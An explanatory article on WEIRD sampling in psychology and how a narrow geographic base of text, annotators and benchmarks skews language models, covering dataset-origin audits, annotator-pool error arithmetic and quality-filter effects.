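# WEIRD samples and the under-representation of non-Western cultures in language-model data, annotation and evaluation

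## What WEIRD means and how a narrow sample distorts language data

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym in 2010 for the societies that supply most of the participants in psychology experiments. Researchers in language technology have since adopted the term. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that people wrote and from the judgements of people hired to rate answers. Its developers then score it on tests that other people wrote. If most of these people come from a few Western countries, the model may work less well for people from other countries, and the tests may not reveal the problem.

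### Two claims about psychology's participants

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made two claims that readers often conflate. The first is that psychologists study a narrow sample of humanity and then write about people in general. The second is that the people in this sample are at or near one end of the range on many traits that vary between populations. Either claim could be true without the other; for example, a narrow sample might happen to resemble everybody else.

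The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett surveyed the leading journals of six branches of psychology for the years 2003 to 2007 and found that 68% of subjects came from the United States. Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel) supplied 96% of subjects but held about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples and 80% of the samples from other countries consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Based on Arnett's count, Henrich and colleagues calculated that a randomly selected American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times likelier to take part in a study than a randomly selected person from outside the West.

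Psychologists had complained for decades about relying on student samples. In *Psychology's Weird Problems*, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs trace the complaint to 1946, when one researcher described the science of human behaviour as largely the science of college sophomores. The share of studies using student samples then rose from 20% in 1949 to 49% in 1959 in a leading social psychology journal, and from 61% in 1969 to 70% in 1979 across a set of four such journals. The critics lacked evidence that this reliance on students mattered, since American students might think and behave much like everyone else. Henrich and colleagues tried to supply that evidence by gathering experiments that researchers had run on several populations.

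Their best-known case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length carry arrowheads pointing in opposite directions and many viewers see one line as longer. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested people in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, varying the lengths of the lines to estimate the point at which people judged them equal. American undergraduates showed the strongest illusion, with one line having to be about a fifth longer than the other before they judged the two equal. For San foragers of the Kalahari, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The proposed explanation was that people who grow up among the carpentered corners of rooms and streets learn visual habits that produce the illusion.

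Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, challenge that explanation. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, the evidence they compiled includes versions of the figure with curved lines, or with dots and no lines, and the illusion persists in both. A theory based on straight edges and corners does not easily explain this. The evidence does not negate the differences measured in the 1960s, but it makes the illusion a less clear demonstration that culture shapes sight than it seemed in 2010.

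The second case comes from economics. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, both keep their shares; if the partner refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish partner would accept any amount above zero. Players in industrialized countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50%, with an even split the most common offer, and they often refuse less than about 30%. Some theorists interpreted this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers later ran the game and related ones with thousands of people in 23 small-scale societies, and in some of the smallest, players made low offers and their partners accepted them. In a comparison of 15 societies, American adults made the second-highest average offer, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the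 partner cannot refuse, the American average was the highest, nearly double that of the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia.

The games are better evidence that cultures vary than that Westerners are unique. The Sursurunga offered more than the Americans, and Henrich and colleagues say that people from industrialized societies are not entirely unique on these measures. The American players were also non-student adults. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs note that American students give less in the dictator game than other Americans do, so psychology's usual participant is probably less extreme on this measure than the American players were. People may also bring different ideas of gifts and debts to the same game. Even so, a narrow sample can mislead. Henrich and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that the theorists had been Tsimane, with all their data from Tsimane villages. Their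 theory of human fairness would have fitted the data well but been wrong about most other people.

### Has the sample widened since?

Psychology's samples have broadened slowly, and in the leading journals mostly within the West. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) repeated Arnett's count on 3,447 articles published in the same six journals from 2014 to 2018.

| Origin of samples | 2003–2007 | 2014–2018 |
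|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% |
| UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 14% | 14% |
| Europe | 13% | 17% |
| Asia | 3% | 4% |
| Africa, Latin America, Middle East, Israel | 1% or less each | 1% or less each |

The decline in the American share of samples depends partly on how samples are counted. Arnett's method counts each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one German study counts as half American and half German. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample separately, the American share in the main social psychology journal rose from 60% to 74%, though the share in the other journals hardly changed.

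In the same journal, students fell from 67% to 39% of American samples, while Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, came to supply 43%. Its workers are younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population, so researchers had partly replaced one convenience sample with another. Builders of language datasets also hire through Mechanical Turk.

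In the most recent count, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined all 1,217 items of human-subjects research published in six leading psychology journals in 2024 and found that 59% of samples came from the United States. If these journals are comparable to those in the earlier counts, the US share has fallen by nine percentage points in roughly two decades. Samples in British journals are not obviously more diverse. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples from five British Psychological Society journals between 2021 and 2023 and found that 8.7% came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

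The trend is somewhat more encouraging outside the flagship journals. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* covers a much wider range of journals and finds that the origin of research became less WEIRD over the period, mostly because of publications from China, while African and Latin American work remained scarce. It measures where research comes from, so the wider spread of participants is an inference. Researchers writing for the Association for Psychological Science counted participants directly in child development studies. They coded the data-collection sites of 3 million participants in five journals, and in both 2011 and 2021 the sites were concentrated in the United States, followed by Western Europe, Australia and China.

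### Objections to the acronym

The term WEIRD can lead people to treat all other societies as alike. In a 2010 post on the blog Neuroanthropology, *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?*, an anthropologist pointed out that contrasting "Western" with "small-scale" societies leaves out the city dwellers of Asia, Africa and Latin America, who may be the largest group of all. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on WEIRD, one of the people who coined the term replies that they warned against this, and compares dividing humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to discovering penguins and then grouping cobras, robins and octopuses together as "non-penguins". The term's inventors also denied that societies line up on a single scale from less to more WEIRD, or that the five letters explain anything.

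The reply is a fair account of what the inventors meant, but others have not kept to that meaning. The same entry criticizes researchers who still treat "non-WEIRD" as a meaningful category and score countries letter by letter. It favors a tool that uses global surveys to estimate the cultural distance between particular populations. A dataset builder who reports that a fifth of the annotators were "non-Western" tells readers very little without naming the countries.

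Another objection is that the acronym makes psychology's samples sound broader than they were. *It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that France, Germany and Sweden are all WEIRD, but the standard participant was much more specific, closer to a white, middle-class American college student. Defenders can point out that the 2010 article itself treats "Western" as too broad. It compares industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with other industrialized ones, Americans with other Westerners, and American students or graduates with other Americans. Its evidence for setting Americans apart from other Westerners was thin, however. According to Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, the article had few direct comparisons on the same tasks to draw on and fell back on social statistics such as working hours and divorce rates. The objection seems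 right about the acronym itself, which does not distinguish an American sample from a Swedish one.

Neuroanthropology calls the WEIRD acronym self-congratulatory because it lists traits Westerners like to use to describe themselves, and jokingly offers "MYOPICS" as an alternative (the M is for materialist, the S for sedentary). The choice of traits also matters for research methods, because wealth or democracy may have little to do with why two groups judge something differently, while child-rearing, which the acronym leaves out, may matter a good deal.

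Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, rejects the premise that convenient samples are a defect in basic psychological science. This position has some merit, since an experimenter who wants to know whether a mental process can occur at all may need only one group of people in whom it occurs. Replication Index also concedes that it is legitimate to study Westerners to answer a question about Westerners, and objects only when the results are claimed to be universal. Neither defence helps much with language data, because a dataset that labels a comment "offensive" without naming a population presents its annotators' view as a fact about the comment.

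### How a language model is made and tested

A developer first collects pretraining text, a very large body of writing taken mostly from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, along with defaults, such as what a wedding involves or what people eat for breakfast when nobody has mentioned a country.

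A narrow sample first enters through the text that developers collect. People who write more online, in the languages and on the sites that developers use, contribute more of this text. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) note in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* that collecting from the web leaves out people with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population.

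A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training data. Hired workers write good answers to sample requests, and raters compare two or more of the model's answers and record which they prefer. In one common method, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other workers label individual comments as hateful or harmless, and developers use these labels to train filters. Usually several people judge each item, and the dataset contains one aggregated label for it, most often the majority's.

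The second point is the annotators, the people who do this writing, rating and labelling. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a demographic study of Mechanical Turk in which 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. They distinguish the biases that result from the two stages of training. Pretraining largely determines a model's knowledge, while later adjustment shapes which parts of that knowledge appear in its output and which preferences it follows. More varied text would therefore not by itself correct the bias introduced by a skewed group of raters.

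The third place a narrow sample can cause distortion is the **benchmark**, a fixed set of test items with answers that its creators consider correct. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models and to choose between versions of their own. A narrow test doesn't change what a model knows, but it can hide a failure, and it favors whichever version does best on the narrow material. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of reading-comprehension measures that assume familiarity with Western literature.

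They also choose not to adopt the term WEIRD in full, because the gaps in AI do not exactly match the five traits it stands for. Mechanical Turk, for example, has many Indian workers, but a pool can rely heavily on one non-Western country and still leave out most of the world.

### The size of the error

The damage done by a skewed pool of annotators can be written down exactly. Let *w* be the Western share of the pool and *p* the Western share of the population whose judgement the dataset is supposed to reflect. Let *mW* and *mN* be the average judgements of Western and non-Western people. The pool's average is then *w* × *mW* + (1 − *w*) × *mN*, and the population's is *p* × *mW* + (1 − *p*) × *mN*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

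error = (*w* − *p*)(*mW* − *mN*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that Western people make up 80% of an annotator pool but 12% of the population, and that 60% of Western people and 40% of others would call a certain comment offensive. Then 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 56% of the pool would call it offensive, compared with 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 40% = 42.4% of the population. The gap of 13.6 points is the difference in Western share (0.68) multiplied by the difference in opinion (20 points). If the dataset keeps the majority's answer, it will label the comment "offensive" even though most of the population would disagree. At these rates, any pool that is more than half Western would produce the same wrong label.

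The two brackets correspond roughly to the two claims of 2010. The first measures how far the sample departs from the population, and the second measures how far the over-sampled people differ from the rest. Henrich and colleagues held that WEIRD people are often outliers, but an ordinary difference is enough to produce an error. The error arises only if both brackets are non-zero, so where the groups agree, a pool that is 80% or even 100% Western gives the right average.

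Henrich and colleagues allowed for this in psychology, accepting tentative generalization from one population where there is good evidence of little variation between populations. An earlier draft, *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009), lists some candidates, including one visual illusion that varies little between societies and the recognition of basic facial expressions. In one analysis of expression recognition, a shared human pattern accounted for 58% of the variance and cultural differences for 9%. Some labelling tasks surely vary little too. Where annotators live should have little effect on whether they find a date in a sentence, but it may affect whether they find an insult, and experiments with annotators from several countries have measured the size of that effect.

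Hiring more annotators from the same pool does not help either. A larger group reduces chance variation, but the formula has no term for the number of people. In the invented example, extra annotators make the result worse because the majority becomes more likely to choose the wrong label. The table gives the probability that a majority vote of randomly drawn annotators returns "offensive", the wrong label for this population.

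| Annotators | Pool 80% Western | Pool 12% Western, like the population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 36% |
| 101 | 89% | 6% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A builder who knows the annotators' backgrounds can instead give more weight to answers from the underrepresented group. But even the correct average, 42.4%, describes neither group in the example, and a reader would need separate results for each group to see that they disagree.

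The result depends heavily on *p*, which depends on whom the dataset is for. If a filter will serve only Western users, *p* is 1, the right figure is 60%, and the same pool is off by four points in the other direction. The formula also applies to benchmarks. Suppose a model answers 90% of Western items correctly but only 70% of the others. It would score 86% on a test with 80% Western material and 72.4% on a test with 12%.

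The formula simplifies by using only two groups, and the objections to the acronym show where this fails. It assumes that the Western annotators are typical of Western people and the others are typical of everyone else. If the Western annotators are mostly young Americans, or nearly all the others live in one country, each mismatch adds its own error, in proportion to that group's share of the pool. Suppose the non-Western fifth of the invented pool all came from a country where 55% of people find the comment offensive, rather than 40%. The pool's figure would rise by another three points, to 59%, but the published share of non-Western annotators would still be 20%.

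## Counts of the countries represented in published datasets

To estimate the error from a skewed sample, researchers must first know which countries its people or texts come from. Those who publish a dataset usually state its language and task but often leave out the country. For years, researchers who studied coverage mostly counted languages rather than countries.

### Counts by language

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much data existed in each. It measured labelled data by the number of entries in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, which distribute datasets to researchers, and unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages.

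| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Much unlabelled text, too little labelled | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | As much unlabelled text as class 5, less labelled | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
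| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers does not explain the ranking. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages. One had 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while the other had 18 million native speakers, 5,500 articles and two entries.

Researchers still use the classes. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of recorded speech in 37 languages, lists the class of every language that has one. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes according to how much text each language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The newest successor to the classes, *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text available for them. It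 finds that 73.6% of languages score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. The scores largely agree with the order of the 2020 classes. Among the 1,882 languages in both lists, the median score rises from 7.7 in class 0 to 95 in the highest class.

None of these counts shows which countries a dataset's text comes from. Spanish is in the top class, but a Spanish dataset may contain text from Spain and none from Peru, so language is a poor proxy for country, let alone for culture.

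### How AtlasNLP identifies countries

In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) counted countries directly, using the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which holds most of the field's conference papers. They began with 119,963 entries from 1952 to 2025, of which 71,847 had abstracts. Using titles and abstracts, a small language model identified 20,277 papers as proposing a dataset. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the dataset's name, task, language and any evidence about countries from the full papers, with page numbers and short quotations, producing 18,035 records.

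The researchers checked 400 of these records by hand and found two recurring faults. Some papers only reused an existing dataset, and the model had sometimes taken a country from an author's university, the language or a passing mention. They tightened the rules and ran a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, over all 18,035 records, with a separate pass to verify each proposed country. This left 13,462 records, and most of the 4,573 removed were for papers that reused a dataset. Each remaining record represents one paper that introduces a dataset, substantially extends one or compiles a new one from existing material, so successive versions of the same dataset can count more than once.

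AtlasNLP distinguishes three levels of evidence about the **represented country**, the country whose people or texts a dataset contains:

- Explicit evidence ties the content, participants, sources or intended population directly to a country, as when the authors say they collected the data there.
- Inferred evidence is indirect but geographically narrow. A dataset in Egyptian Arabic, for example, probably represents Egypt.
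- A record with neither kind of evidence stays unattributed. English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili alone never establishes a country.

For example, the model first assigned one dataset of conversations to the United States because its creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh. But they had described their participants only as native English speakers, who could have lived anywhere, so the final record lists no country.

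To test the result, the team compared it with a second collection of 1,480 entries that contributors had curated by searching country by country, and confidently matched 225 datasets. The automated version seldom named a wrong country, as the curated version supported 94.7% of its explicit country assignments. But it missed about half of the countries it should have found, giving one for only 87 of the 181 matched datasets (48.1%) for which the curators had explicit evidence.

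### Which countries appear

Nwatu and colleagues could establish an explicit country for 2,447 of the 13,462 records, or 18.2%. Adding inferred countries raises the share to 26.0%, leaving 74% with no country. The automated version missed many countries in the comparison, so 18.2% probably underestimates how often authors name one. If it missed them at the same rate across all records, the true share would be about 38%, still less than half, although the curated datasets are not a random sample.

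A dataset can represent several countries, so the 2,447 records contain 4,421 country mentions. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of them. Of the 197 countries, 39 have no mentions, and 121 have ten or fewer.

The United States has the most records (631), followed by two non-Western countries, China (368) and India (233). Their large populations partly explain their high rank. Still, India has more than a sixth of the world's people but about 5% of the mentions, while the United States has about 4% of the people and 14% of the mentions.

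Coverage looks thinner still when the records are divided by task. AtlasNLP has 30 task categories, such as machine translation and question answering, giving 5,910 pairs of country and task. Of these pairs, 79.2% have no record with an explicit country, and 75.0% are still empty when inferred countries are included. Some of these gaps are expected, since 4,421 mentions scattered at random over the pairs would leave about 47% of them empty. The rest reflect concentration in a few countries and tasks. Among the 77 countries with at least ten records, the median country has data for 11 of the 30 tasks. In Belgium, 81% of the 26 records fall in three tasks.

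Some empty pairs do not need to be filled. A separate dataset from each country may have little use in categories such as "Machine Learning for NLP" and "Efficient / Low-Resource Methods". An empty pair matters more for question answering or safety, where the right answer can depend on where the user lives.

### Who makes the datasets

AtlasNLP also records the **producer country**, where the institutions that made a dataset are located. The researchers took this from the authors' affiliations, which are much easier to find. 98.2% of records have a producer country, and the main one was correct in all 100 records they checked by hand. Comparing the producer country with the country the data is about shows how often outsiders make the data.

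| Country | Records about it | Share with a maker in the country | Share of its output about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28 | 0.786 | 0.278 |
| China | 364 | 0.747 | 0.615 |
| United States | 620 | 0.597 | 0.265 |
| India | 227 | 0.537 | 0.513 |
| Brazil | 70 | 0.386 | 0.600 |
| Nigeria | 37 | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| Russia | 50 | 0.140 | 0.700 |
| Egypt | 55 | 0.109 | 0.115 |

Egypt's 0.109 means that an Egyptian institution helped make only 6 of the 55 datasets that represent Egypt. The figure for Nigeria is 8 of 37, and for China 272 of 364. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, domestic institutions helped make fewer than half of the datasets that represent the country.

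For the last column, the researchers pair each country that made a dataset with each country represented in it. If a Danish team publishes a dataset about ten countries, including Denmark, Denmark gets ten pairs, and only one of them concerns Denmark. A low figure can therefore come from a few broad datasets. Some figures also rest on little data. Russia's 0.700, for example, represents seven pairs out of ten. The overall concentration is clearer. American institutions account for 21.3% of all pairs, and the ten largest producers account for 61%.

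A dataset made abroad may still be the work of people from the culture it represents, because an affiliation does not show where a researcher grew up. AfriSpeech-Dialog contains English conversations from Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and AtlasNLP lists the dataset's producer country as the United States. A Nigerian researcher at an American university would count as an American producer. The producer country also does not show who annotated the data, and authors document this unevenly.

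Wealth and institutions partly explain the pattern. High-income countries have a much higher median number of records than the other income groups, and countries with more universities tend to have more records (a correlation of 0.65 on logarithmic scales). However, populous countries tend to have more universities and more records, and the correlation does not adjust for population, so it is weak evidence that building universities would by itself produce datasets.

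*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond the ACL Anthology and found an even stronger Western concentration. It traced 3,916 public datasets to organizations in 67 countries, using dataset platforms, regional catalogues and published surveys. It measured the volume of data, so larger datasets count for more. North American and European organizations accounted for 93% of the text, and African and South American organizations for less than 0.2% of the content. The number of countries and languages grew each year, but their relative shares did not become significantly more equal after 2013. The text in this audit was post-training data, so it provides little evidence about the much larger collections used for pretraining.

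### Records without a country

In AtlasNLP, 70.7% of the records without an explicit country include English, compared with 49.9% of those with one, so the attributed records are not representative of the rest. Many of the unattributed datasets probably contain American or British material whose origin seemed too obvious to mention. If so, the published ranking understates the share of the English-speaking West, although the unattributed records could also include English data from India or Nigeria.

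A country missing from the automated count may still have datasets. The curators also searched GitHub, national data portals and regional collections, and found datasets explicitly tied to 192 of the 197 countries. At least 34 of the 39 missing countries therefore have a dataset. Nwatu and colleagues describe low counts as gaps in what the ACL literature documents, and the evidence supports no broader claim.

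Extending the count to other sources would be difficult. Hugging Face, the largest public platform for such datasets, hosts more than 900,000, but its records have no field for the represented country. They do have a field for the uploader's region, but this appears to reflect account defaults. Over 80% of the records lack even a language or task label.

### Participants in computing research

In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) used methods close to those Arnett used for psychology to count participants in papers published from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. They could determine participants' countries for only 1,076 (38.9%) of the 2,768 papers with human participants. In those 1,076 papers, 73% of samples came from Western countries, and 102 of the world's 195 countries supplied no participants. Convenience explains much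 of this, since 81% of the papers had participants from a country where at least one author worked.

Linxen and colleagues also noticed that authors rarely gave the country when readers could assume it was the United States. This makes 73% a conservative figure and supports the suspicion that many of AtlasNLP's unattributed English records are American.

Samples at CHI became more varied, but unevenly. The non-Western share rose from 16% in 2016 to 29% in 2017, then fell to 23% and recovered to 30% by 2019. The American share dropped sharply in 2019, when the conference met in Glasgow, so the venue may have affected who submitted papers.

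Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, could use only 128 of the 416 papers from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) between 2018 and 2022. In 84% of these, all the participants came from Western countries, compared with 76% of papers at CHI. In 63% of the FAccT papers they used, all the participants came from the United States.

Reuse of old datasets contributes to this. Seventy percent of the FAccT papers relied entirely on existing data, and a few datasets recur often, such as a set of American income records (23 papers) and one of American criminal defendants (21 papers). Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset's participants again each time a paper used it, so 1,000 people in a German credit dataset became 13,000. This exaggerates the number of people but shows how heavily researchers depend on them. AtlasNLP gives every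 dataset the same weight, however many researchers use it. The datasets in use could therefore be more geographically concentrated than those published.

ICWSM, a conference on social media research, has the lowest Western share. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, found that only 37% of 420 papers used exclusively Western data. Their method probably explains part of the difference. When a paper did not state where users lived, the researchers assumed that they were spread across countries in proportion to the platform's popularity in each country. A Twitter dataset of unknown origin therefore counted as international, even if most of its users were American. The researchers acknowledge that the conference looks more Western without this assumption.

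Counts in neighbouring fields mostly resemble those for CHI and FAccT. In human-robot interaction, *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reports that 75% of the 272 studies with a stated location took place in Western countries. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) finds that most papers in its field examined only WEIRD countries. Peters and Carman's *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* reviews studies that test whether people understand an AI system's explanations. According to Global Bar's *AI* (2024), an article about the review, 81.3% of the studies that reported cultural background sampled only WEIRD populations, and 70.1% extended their conclusions beyond the population they had studied.

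More recent work has reused the conference counts or examined where authors come from. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares the scores of five language models with those of CHI, FAccT and ICWSM. Garcia Lopez, López Alet and colleagues (2026), in *How international are international computing conferences?*, traced the origins of papers at 13 conferences on computer systems and found that four of the most prestigious had begun to reflect Asia's growing output only in the past four years. Such a count does not show whose data the papers used. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), a review of a small computing workshop, covers both authorship and content. About 60% of the workshop's recent papers mention non-WEIRD countries or use global language, but few authors work outside the United States and Europe, and the reviewers caution that writing about a place is different from working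 with people there.

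## Audits of training text: where it comes from and which cultures it describes

Published datasets are much smaller than the text developers use for pretraining. Pretraining documents usually come with a web address and a detected language but no country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in two public collections, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages).

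### How FineWeb-CLaR assigns a region

The method labels a page with a country based only on the page's address, so the writer, the readers and the server may all be in other countries.

The researchers first built a lookup table matching websites to countries, using a sample of Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026. For each record, they compared the address with the language settings declared by the page and its server, and gave the most likely country a weighted vote. A country ending such as .fr counted for 3 points if both settings agreed with it and 2 points if there were no settings to check. A folder or subdomain such as "/uk" counted for 1.5 points by itself. A country-specific server setting on a plain .com address counted for nothing, because hosting companies often insert such settings by default. The researchers added a site to the table if one country had at least 70% of its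 votes and at least 3 points. The top confidence grade required 90% of the votes, 20 points and three separate crawls.

They then ran every document through a fixed sequence of checks and kept the first match.

| Evidence, in order of priority | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| A country setting written into the address | 0.05% |
| The site and its first folder, found in the table | 0.72% |
| The full host name, found in the table | 11.19% |
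| The registered domain, found in the table | 3.06% |
| A country code elsewhere in the address | 1.11% |
| A country ending, except those popular abroad, such as .tv and .ai | 9.49% |
| No match | 74.39% |

Only 25.61% of documents received a region, mainly because so many addresses use generic endings such as .com. Most of the documents without a region are in English. Al Ghussin and colleagues also give totals for an earlier snapshot, which contains all of FineWeb-2 but only a sample of FineWeb. Subtracting that snapshot from the full collection leaves 25.4 billion English documents, of which about 19% have a region. The rate for the other languages works out at nearly 60%. English text is therefore the hardest to place, as it was among the published datasets that AtlasNLP counted.

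The labels are also rough. The researchers compared samples of them with the locale given in each page's code, where there was one. The two matched for 41.4% of addresses in the top confidence grade and 9.6% in the lowest. Neither reliably shows where a page comes from, so a mismatch doesn't prove the label wrong, but a single page's label is weak evidence of its origin. Many regional samples are also narrow, with one website supplying more than half of the documents in 34% of the locales that the researchers examined for topics.

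### Topics, and the benchmarks that cover them

Al Ghussin and colleagues classified what the pages describe using a published taxonomy that divides culture into 14 categories, including knowledge, norms and morals, dialects and relationships. They took up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 locales. A model converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and software grouped similar documents into topics, about 135 per locale after merging near-duplicates. The researchers compared the average of each topic's documents with a written description of each category, giving every topic 14 weights that add up to one. A language model then reviewed the three best matches for nearly every topic and changed the main category in 7.1% of cases. For example, it placed an American topic about restaurants under "Concepts" and a Hindi topic about Indian culture under "Knowledge".

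The final category label matched the human consensus on only 22.4% of the topics checked, so results that depend on the exact category are less reliable than those that depend mostly on the volume of text.

The comparison with benchmarks depends mostly on volume. Two of the researchers labelled 277 cultural benchmarks by hand, using the same 14 categories and 19 world regions, which give 266 combinations. All 266 had at least 50 documents, the threshold for counting as having text, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in ten, Central Asia in seven and Middle Africa in six.

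The result for text is weaker than it sounds. Fifty documents is a very low threshold in a collection of 30.9 billion, and every topic counts partly toward every category, so a region with plenty of text will fill all 14 cells almost automatically. When the researchers assigned each topic wholly to one category, the regional cells stayed full, but the share of category-locale pairs with neither text nor a benchmark rose from 7.7% to 37.6%.

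The gap in benchmarks is easier to trust because it is based on hand labels. If anything, it understates the shortage, since a single benchmark is enough to count a category as covered in a locale. The gap also extends to wealthy Western places. British English, the largest locale with 1.33 billion documents, has no benchmark for eight of the 14 categories.

An earlier version of the analysis found no text or benchmarks for some regions, including the entire Caribbean. That version used all of FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English, but only about a fiftieth of FineWeb, which is in English.

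| Region | English documents, sample | English documents, full | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 1.4 million | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Oceania | 13.8 million | 719.0 million | 0.3 million |
| Central America | 0.4 million | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Middle Africa | 0.4 million | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central Asia | 0.1 million | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

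Restoring the missing English text removed the blind spots, while the amount of text in the regions' other main languages stayed the same. The earlier version probably also counted coverage more strictly, since even the sample had 1.4 million English documents for the Caribbean, far more than 50. Much of the Caribbean's English text may well be local, because English is an official language in many of its countries. This is less likely for Middle Africa's English text, and some of its 20.5 million documents may come from international sites with a regional address.

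The audit also found differences between regions that share a language, which a count by language would miss. For each pair of such regions, the researchers compared the mixes of categories using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Arabic text from Egypt and Morocco differed by 0.079, English text from India and the United States by 0.071, and Chinese text from China and Taiwan by 0.047. To see what chance alone would produce, they split each locale's documents randomly in half and compared the halves. In 95% of the splits the distance was below 0.0019.

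The regional differences are about 25 to 40 times the chance level, and they stayed well above it when the researchers scrambled the category labels at the observed error rate. The differences are small in absolute terms and may partly reflect which kinds of website each country has. Still, a developer can't assume that Arabic text from Egypt covers the same subjects as Arabic text from Morocco.

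### What filters remove

Developers seldom train on everything in a collection like FineWeb. Many keep only the pages that a quality filter scores highly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a common method, in which developers choose a set of texts they consider good, train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary web pages, score every page and keep the highest-scoring ones. The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, which may have little to do with quality. In one case, it learned to separate them by document length.

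A filter can remove non-Western text without any rule about countries. If its examples of good text come mostly from American and British sites, a well-written page about Lagos may score poorly because its names, subjects and style are rare in those examples. If 10% of American pages passed but only 5% of Nigerian ones, the ratio of Nigerian to American text would fall by half.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that filters trained on Wikipedia and the OpenWebText collection tended to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) found that quality filters often excluded particular communities and topics. Both studies predate the filters now in use.

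Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, tested newer quality classifiers. They translated about 5 million web documents in 100 languages into English and scored the translations with two widely used English classifiers, one of which rates pages for educational value. They then trained a small network to predict the scores from the original text. If English classifiers reflect an English idea of quality, this procedure should spread it to the other languages. They kept the top 10% of documents in each language and trained models on them.

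They found no clear loss of regional knowledge. On INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge, their smallest multilingual models scored 29.1% and 29.4% with the two adapted filters, and 28.2% without a quality classifier. Their largest models scored 38.2% and 38.6% with the filters, and 38.0% without a classifier. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the largest model scored 61.6% with the adapted educational filter, 61.4% with a filter trained on multilingual examples, and 59.3% with a version of the educational filter trained only on English text.

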